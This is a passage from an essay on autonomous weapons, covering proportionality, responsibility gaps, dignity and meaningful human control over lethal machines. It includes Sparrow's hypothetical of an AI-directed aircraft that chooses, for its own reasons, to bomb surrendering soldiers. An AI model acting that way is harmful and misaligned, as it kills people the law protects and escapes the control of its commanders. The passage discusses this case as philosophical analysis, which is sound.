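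This is persuasive for uniforms and tanks, but less so for surrender, given the disagreement over white flags. Heller also accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He says an army may attack a tank carrying wounded soldiers "subject to proportionality", but no visible sign can settle whether an attack is proportionate.

Suppose that an ammunition truck has stopped beside a block of flats. Software with good sensors and records of past strikes estimates a 60% chance that an attack would kill no civilians, a 30% chance that it would kill two and a 10% chance that it would kill ten. The expected number of deaths is

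(0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.6

A machine might well be better than a tired officer at estimating how many people a strike will kill. Investigators could check by counting the dead after many strikes and comparing the counts with the estimates.

Deciding whether 1.6 expected deaths is too many is a different task. Write A for the military advantage of destroying the truck and w for the amount of advantage that would justify one expected civilian death. The attack is proportionate if

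A ≥ 1.6 × w

Part of A is a forecast about the battle, which software might help with. But w is a value judgment, which no sensor can measure. Two careful officers could accept the same estimate and disagree about whether to attack without either being wrong about the facts. Even using the expected number of deaths involves a moral choice, because it treats a one-in-ten chance of killing ten people as no worse than the certainty of killing one, and some officers would reject that. The law rules out extreme answers, such as killing fifty people to destroy one truck, but it leaves a wide range of answers open.

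A machine can get w, the weight it gives to civilian harm, from a commander who sets it beforehand, as with the limit on civilian deaths in targeting software. The commander then makes the moral judgement. The machine can instead learn w from past decisions, but this blends the values of officers who disagreed with one another, including any who cared too little about civilians. Or it can give a person its estimate and wait for an answer, which requires time and a working communications link.

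Supporters of machine authority can reply that officers don't apply a steady value of w either. The same officer may accept more deaths late at night, or in a village where his friends died. A fixed value would apply equally to every village, and a parliament or a court could examine it if the army disclosed it. These would be real gains, and they suit a rule that the commander can change during the battle, because a truck that hardly matters in the morning may be carrying the enemy's last shells by the afternoon.

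Heller's test is whether the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do. The test therefore has a clear meaning when the task is to recognise a tank or estimate how many people an explosion will kill. It has much less meaning for w, because investigators have no correct answer against which to score the machine or the officer. They can measure only how often the machine agrees with people, who may be wrong.

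## Responsibility and dignity when no person decides

If engineers built a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier and weighed civilian deaths as a careful officer would, the argument from results would favour using it. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object, either because nobody could properly be held responsible for the deaths it caused or because no person had thought about the victims before it killed them.

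### Machines that nobody controls

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's paper *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the ordinary rule that people answer for what they control. Under this rule, the manufacturer is responsible for the damage if a machine does not work as its manual describes. Otherwise the operator is responsible, because she could predict what the machine would do.

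Software that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them. The delay is not a defect either, since a system that learns by trial has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame anyone for a harm that nobody could control or foresee.

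He thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, so he wanted morality and law to adapt. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow reached nearly the opposite conclusion about weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead.

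The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. In any case, a machine that learns from experience will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander took a risk when she launched the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, her orders influence but don't determine what it does, and he thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to punish her.

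The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that would make people feel remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person whose destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers.

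He compares the machines in between to child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children are too young to answer for what they do. When a child soldier kills civilians, it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, because an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because the laws of war lose much of their force if there is nobody to prosecute.

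Keeping a person in the loop would not entirely solve the problem. Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that a fighter pilot may decide to fire because software has labelled an aircraft hostile, and he asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong. The staff who relied on Maven before the Minab strike were in a similar position.

### Commanders, states and accidents

The most common reply is that commanders can be held responsible for deploying weapons whose behavior they cannot predict. Much as Filler does, Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons too.

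A commander does not have to foresee a particular death to be responsible for it. Suppose tests show that one launch in 100 kills somebody the law protects, and she orders 200 launches. She cannot know which ones will go wrong, but she should expect about two wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

She therefore cannot claim that such a death was unforeseeable, only that the risk was worth taking. If it was not, she was reckless or negligent, and lawyers have long experience of judging both. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* reviews the legal doctrines that the scholar Neha Jain has collected for this purpose.

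This reply depends on somebody having measured the risk. If the army has never tested the weapon in a city like this one, or if it updated the software last week, nobody knows whether the figure is one in 100 or one in five. Then the fault lies in launching the weapon at all, or in telling the commander it was ready. An army can stop a weapon from learning once it is in use, which removes the feature that worried Matthias most, but the commander still may not know how software that no longer changes will react to a scene nobody tested.

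Sparrow could answer that his robot makes decisions, so it is more than an unreliable weapon. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that this picture is incoherent. In his view, a machine that makes genuine decisions is responsible for them, and if it makes none, the responsibility problem is the familiar one of people acting together through an institution. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a fairly good answer, since children make decisions for which we do not hold them fully responsible. But no weapon in service is much like a child. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the drones now used in Ukraine seem closer to those weapons than to his robot. Somebody could therefore usually be held responsible for the harm that present weapons cause, but armed forces may arrange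 things so that nobody is.

A government could also accept liability in advance by promising to pay for every unlawful death its autonomous weapons cause, whoever was at fault. States already owe reparation when their forces break the law of war, so the main change would be that victims would no longer have to prove a violation. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) mentions a similar Australian proposal for self-driving cars, which would make the software's maker liable for accidents that happen while the software is driving. She does not think this is enough for war, because war is political and force in war is often meant to harm people, so she wants to tie each use of a weapon to particular officers.

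Compensation and blame serve different purposes. A family may get more from a reliable payment than from a trial that never happens, but a rich state could treat the payments as a running cost. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, nobody stood trial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. People had made every important decision on that ship, so human control did not guarantee that anyone would be punished, and the state could pay without finding anyone to blame.

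Some deaths in war are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the peacetime example of a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war. He objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with antipersonnel mines. His objection to a particular autonomous weapon therefore depends on how often nobody would be responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kept good records and named the officer behind each launch might be able to find someone responsible more often than armies do now.

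The perfect weapon would never bomb surrendering soldiers, so there would be no war crime for anyone to answer for. But Sparrow also wants somebody to take responsibility for the lawful killing of enemies. The officer who set the weapon to attack soldiers in a certain valley can explain why she did so, but to explain why this man died and the man beside him did not, she could only describe how the software works.

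### Being killed without being considered

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a human makes it properly. In a passage that Devitt quotes, he says the person who verifies the target and starts the attack must have time to deliberate, be well trained and informed, and be accountable for the result.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, similarly warned in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable even if they could comply with the law. His reason was that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. When he presented the report, he said that taking any life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert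 urges global pause in creation of robots*. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of the life it takes because it is not alive.

When a drone kills a man because his outline matches a profile, no human being has considered whether to kill him. A soldier who looked at him through a sight and fired would have considered it and could have decided not to. Better sensors would not change this, so the argument from dignity applies even to a perfect machine.

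But soldiers have long killed people they did not choose individually, as Heller pointed out. An artillery crew that shells a wood does not know who is in it, and bomber crews and soldiers who lay mines usually do not see the people they kill. If the man killed by the drone has suffered an indignity, so have most of the people killed by modern weapons, including many lawful targets.

Supporters of the argument can accept part of this. Many of them also oppose mines, and some of the bombing was plainly wrong. For artillery, they can point out that a shell kills whoever happens to be there, whereas the drone compares people with one another and selects some of them to die. Being selected for death by a program is arguably worse than being hit by a weapon that selects no one. This distinction has the advantage of applying to weapons that select people and not to guns that shoot down missiles.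 It also has an awkward consequence, since using a weapon that picks out one armed man may show more respect for everybody else in the street than firing a shell that kills them all.

The argument also applies to some killings that a person approves. If +972's sources are right about how briefly officers reviewed Lavender's targets, a person decided on each one, but with little of the deliberation that Asaro and Heyns had in mind.

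Other critics doubt that "dignity" is the right word. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that people use it too freely for things they strongly disapprove of, and he could not see why it should matter to a victim whether the bomber overhead had a crew. In 2019 Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, granted the dignity argument's emotional force but advised campaigners not to rely on it heavily, because dignity has several meanings and other weapons also violate it. She thought the need for human control and the difficulty of obeying the law were stronger arguments.

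Sparrow returned to the subject in an article about robots and respect, which he discussed in *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016). He still thought autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but he conceded the strongest version of this argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is just a means by which soldiers kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends partly on convention.

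Convention can be a serious basis for a moral rule. Only convention determines how to treat a dead enemy, yet soldiers who mutilate a corpse show contempt for him because everyone involved understands the act that way. But conventions change, and if armies let machines select people as targets for thirty years, as navies have let guns select missiles, people may stop finding it degrading. The dignity argument is therefore more useful for keeping a practice from starting than for ending one. It also seems too weak to rely on alone. Someone who would let many more civilians die so that a human considers each target has to explain why this consideration is worth more to those civilians than their lives.

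### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what makes human control meaningful. They began from the problem that an operator can be in the loop and still control very little. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the way they came to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble outside and knows he should help, but cannot leave the house, is not responding to reasons. Someone who acts after being brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

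They derive a condition they call tracking from the idea of responding to reasons. A weapon's behavior must vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a system that meets the condition would detect children in a house if there were any, and would not report any if there were none. It must be reliable in situations that might have arisen as well as in those that did. A network that classifies trucks as military because they are near trees would fail this condition, even if it performed well in trials.

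Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the weapon must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for it. She need not be in control during the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but we trace the crash back to his decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commander, and the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, there is a responsibility gap even though everyone means well.

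Suppose a ship is alone in the open sea with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the captain wants to destroy incoming missiles and spare everything else. Almost nothing there except a missile will meet the conditions she has set, so tracking is good, although it would be worse near a busy airfield. Tracing is also good if she has trained with the gun and chose the mode herself. She would score zero on the entropy measure of responsibility while the gun was firing, but she is plainly responsible for what it does.

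One of the two conditions can hold without the other. In 1996 the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen survived. The gun had failed to distinguish the aircraft from the target, but investigators traced the accident to an officer who gave the firing order too early.

A drone without a radio link might search a city for enemy fighters. Its commander wants to kill people who are taking part in the fighting and spare everyone else, including fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The drone's camera can probably pick out an adult carrying something long. But the object may be a tripod, or the person may be a shopkeeper guarding his stock with a rifle, or a fighter who has given up and is limping home. In each case the commander has no reason to attack, but the person looks almost the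 same on camera as an active fighter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 could not meet the tracking condition in such places without supervision.

A more capable machine might recognise the tripod and the limp. But if the two sides had agreed a ceasefire ten minutes earlier, or the commander had just learned that the fighters were holding hostages, the drone would still be acting on her old reasons. Even perfect recognition would not solve this problem, because the drone would have no contact with the person whose reasons count.

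Tracing responsibility is also difficult in the city. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom the two philosophers cite, writes that before sending out such a weapon, a general should consider, among other things, whether it can obey the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A busy general may sign the order without being able to answer any of these questions.

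An attack can satisfy both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who uses a weapon to kill civilians, knowing that it cannot spare them, controls it in this sense, and a court could convict her. The theory also leaves open whose reasons a weapon should track and how reliably. But it explains why the gun and the drone are so different, even though a person authorised both in advance and nobody approves each shot.

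### Decisions written down in advance

Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a formal "advance control directive", in which commanders would record beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for people to follow. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

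The preparation matters more than the document. The commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow the simulation down for a system that reacts in milliseconds, so that people could examine each decision, and speed it up for an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people stayed attentive. The commander would then sign a directive that describes the weapon and its weak points, the conditions and missions for which it is approved, the commander's goals and the risks she accepts, and who is responsible for each function. The directive would also require the weapon to keep records for review. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, its users should have to set out the justification in this form. She does not claim that any particular weapon is justified.

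This would make it much easier to trace responsibility to a person. A named officer would have spent many hours learning how the weapon behaves, so she could not easily claim later that she had not understood it. Devitt borrows another useful rule from medicine, where a patient's consent counts for little if her doctors misled her. If a commander signs with only partial information, much of the responsibility should pass to whoever withheld the rest.

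Directives do less for tracking. Devitt acknowledges that they have often disappointed in medicine, because a patient's condition near death changes quickly and rarely in the way the patient imagined when signing. In war, the enemy also looks for situations that the directive does not cover, and may put out cardboard wheels to fool a sensor into reporting with 95% confidence that it has found a truck. Devitt gives the example of the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, when a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster. A machine under a directive cannot abandon a bad plan the way soldiers can.

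The medical comparison is weakest at two other points. A relative or doctor is normally at the bedside to interpret the patient's wishes, but nobody can interpret the commander's directive for a drone without a communications link. The patient also signs her own directive, whereas the people in the street below the drone have agreed to nothing. The commander's directive can therefore be evidence of careful thought, but not that those people accepted the risk.

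### Whether each attack needs its own decision

Roorda, a legal scholar whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, believes that NATO's existing targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under human control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Asaro believes that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control in advance, but they doubt that following a procedure is enough to give commanders the understanding that tracing requires.

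It seems right in principle that a captain can make the final judgement at noon about missiles that arrive at three. Her judgement covers a later attack if she would have decided the same way on seeing it. An army could test this by recording what a weapon's sensors detected, showing a sample of cases to officers who do not know what the weapon did, and asking whether they would have fired. If they would have held fire against only one missile in a thousand, requiring approval for each shot would add little besides delay. If they would have spared one in five of the people a drone killed in a city, the commander did not really decide on those deaths, even if she signed the order.

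It also matters whether a commander can change her mind after launch. If she can recall the weapon, she still has the final say while it flies. Without a link, her last judgement is the one she made at launch, and it becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. This supports short missions in places where little can change, limits much like those the ICRC wants.

Humans can keep final authority over attacks on missiles, and perhaps on warships in an empty sea, without deciding on each attack. For attacks on people in a city, final authority currently requires a decision each time, because people's status can change too quickly for commanders to account for in any directive. If machines one day passed the officers' test there too, and stayed in contact with their commanders, the case for a separate decision would rest mainly on dignity. Armies might reasonably accept some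 military disadvantage to preserve it, but it would be much harder to ask civilians to accept a higher risk of death. A human decision would benefit the target only if the person deciding had enough time and information to refuse.
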